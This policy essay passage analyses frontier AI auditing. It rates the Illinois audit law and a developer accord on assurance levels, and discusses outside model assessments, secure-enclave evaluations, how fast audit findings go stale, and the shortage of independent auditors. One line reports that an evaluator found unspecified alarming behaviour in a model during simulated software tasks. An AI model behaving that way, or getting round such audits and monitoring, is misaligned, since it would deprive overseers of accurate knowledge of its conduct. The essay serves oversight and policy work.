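The Illinois audit has several features of AAL-2. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines how the company governs itself and must describe the evidence. But the act sets no minimum length for the work and doesn't require the auditor to test a model or confirm which version the company runs. An auditor could probably satisfy the law by reading records and interviewing staff. The audit would then approach AAL-2 for the organisation but fall below AAL-1 for the model. A report that claims a level should therefore state separate levels for the model and the organisation, since a single level would obscure this difference.

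The act also lets the developer pay for the audit, which AAL-3 does not allow. A developer could go beyond the law's requirements by having an independent fund pay, but it has no obvious reason to.

The accord is harder to assign to a level because it does not address access, time or evidence. Its scope is fairly broad, since the auditor examines controls over both training and use. The result could reach AAL-2 or fall short of AAL-1, depending on contracts that the public may never see.

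The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that an audit is affordable. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue. The maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so skipping the first audit might cost a developer no more than hiring a good auditor. The fine of up to $3 million for later violations is a better deterrent, and bad publicity may deter developers more than either fine.

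### An outside look at Claude Mythos 5.2

Most outside assessments of frontier developers rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish.

METR's examination of Claude Mythos 5.2 went somewhat further, because Anthropic supplied some information in addition to ordinary interface access. METR also estimated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which lets readers compare its figure with the company's own judgement.

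This work belongs at about AAL-1 on the AAL scale. An assessor with interface access can discover a model's dangerous abilities, but has to trust the company about how it trained the model, which other models it runs and whether the safeguards stay switched on. The UK's AI Security Institute faced a similar limit when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated software projects. It found alarming behaviour, but such tests could not show who at OpenAI had approved the release, or on what evidence.

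Evaluators can get deeper access without either side giving up its secrets, at least on a small scale. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that runs an evaluation inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip, so the evaluator cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they have done this only with small systems that no customer uses.

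### How quickly findings go out of date

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, and Mythos 5.2 followed 48 days later, on 9 November. If a three-week audit of Opus 5.5 had begun on 22 September, Opus 5.5 would have remained the company's latest model for less than four weeks after the audit ended. A three-month audit would have ended about six weeks after Mythos 5.2 came out.

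*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine each part of a company about as often as it changes. They would review what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's responses to users, and alert the auditor if it went outside agreed limits. Each finding would lapse automatically when its stated conditions no longer held. For example, a finding about biological safeguards could expire when the developer replaces the filter that blocks dangerous requests.

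By this standard, the yearly Illinois audit works well for checking a company's management but poorly for checking its models. A finding that the head of safety can stop a release may still be true after five new models. The act also requires more frequent reports, but these are self-assessments. Developers must publish a summary of risks with each new model and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The act does not require an early audit after a release or an accident.

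The criteria can also change during the year. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in August 2026. Illinois gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, so an auditor will have to judge each release by the version in force at the time. A company that loosened a threshold in June and released a model in July would have complied, and readers would have to check the justification to see whether the company had changed the threshold to fit the model.

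### Too few auditors

The accord gave six very large companies 28 days from its announcement on 3 December to hire auditors for work that few organisations have ever done. The companies need audit teams that understand model behaviour, computer security, biology and corporate governance. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor subcontract the specialised parts or form a consortium, and that an accreditation programme certify people in particular subjects. That would be quicker than waiting for firms that can do the whole audit.

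Rules on independence worsen the shortage of good auditors in the short run. Many of the people who know how frontier models fail work for the developers, and the paper proposes a cooling-off period before they can audit and before auditors can join a developer. Dropping the rule for that reason would be a mistake, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has much the same incentive to please it as one who hopes for another contract. Developers that share the few good auditors may also give them less access, for fear that secrets will reach competitors.

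Illinois has left developers and auditors time to prepare. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, to find and fix problems early. Trials in 2027 would also give auditors practice before their reports have legal consequences. But the act neither requires developers to publish the trial results nor prevents them from trying out two firms and hiring the more lenient one in 2028.
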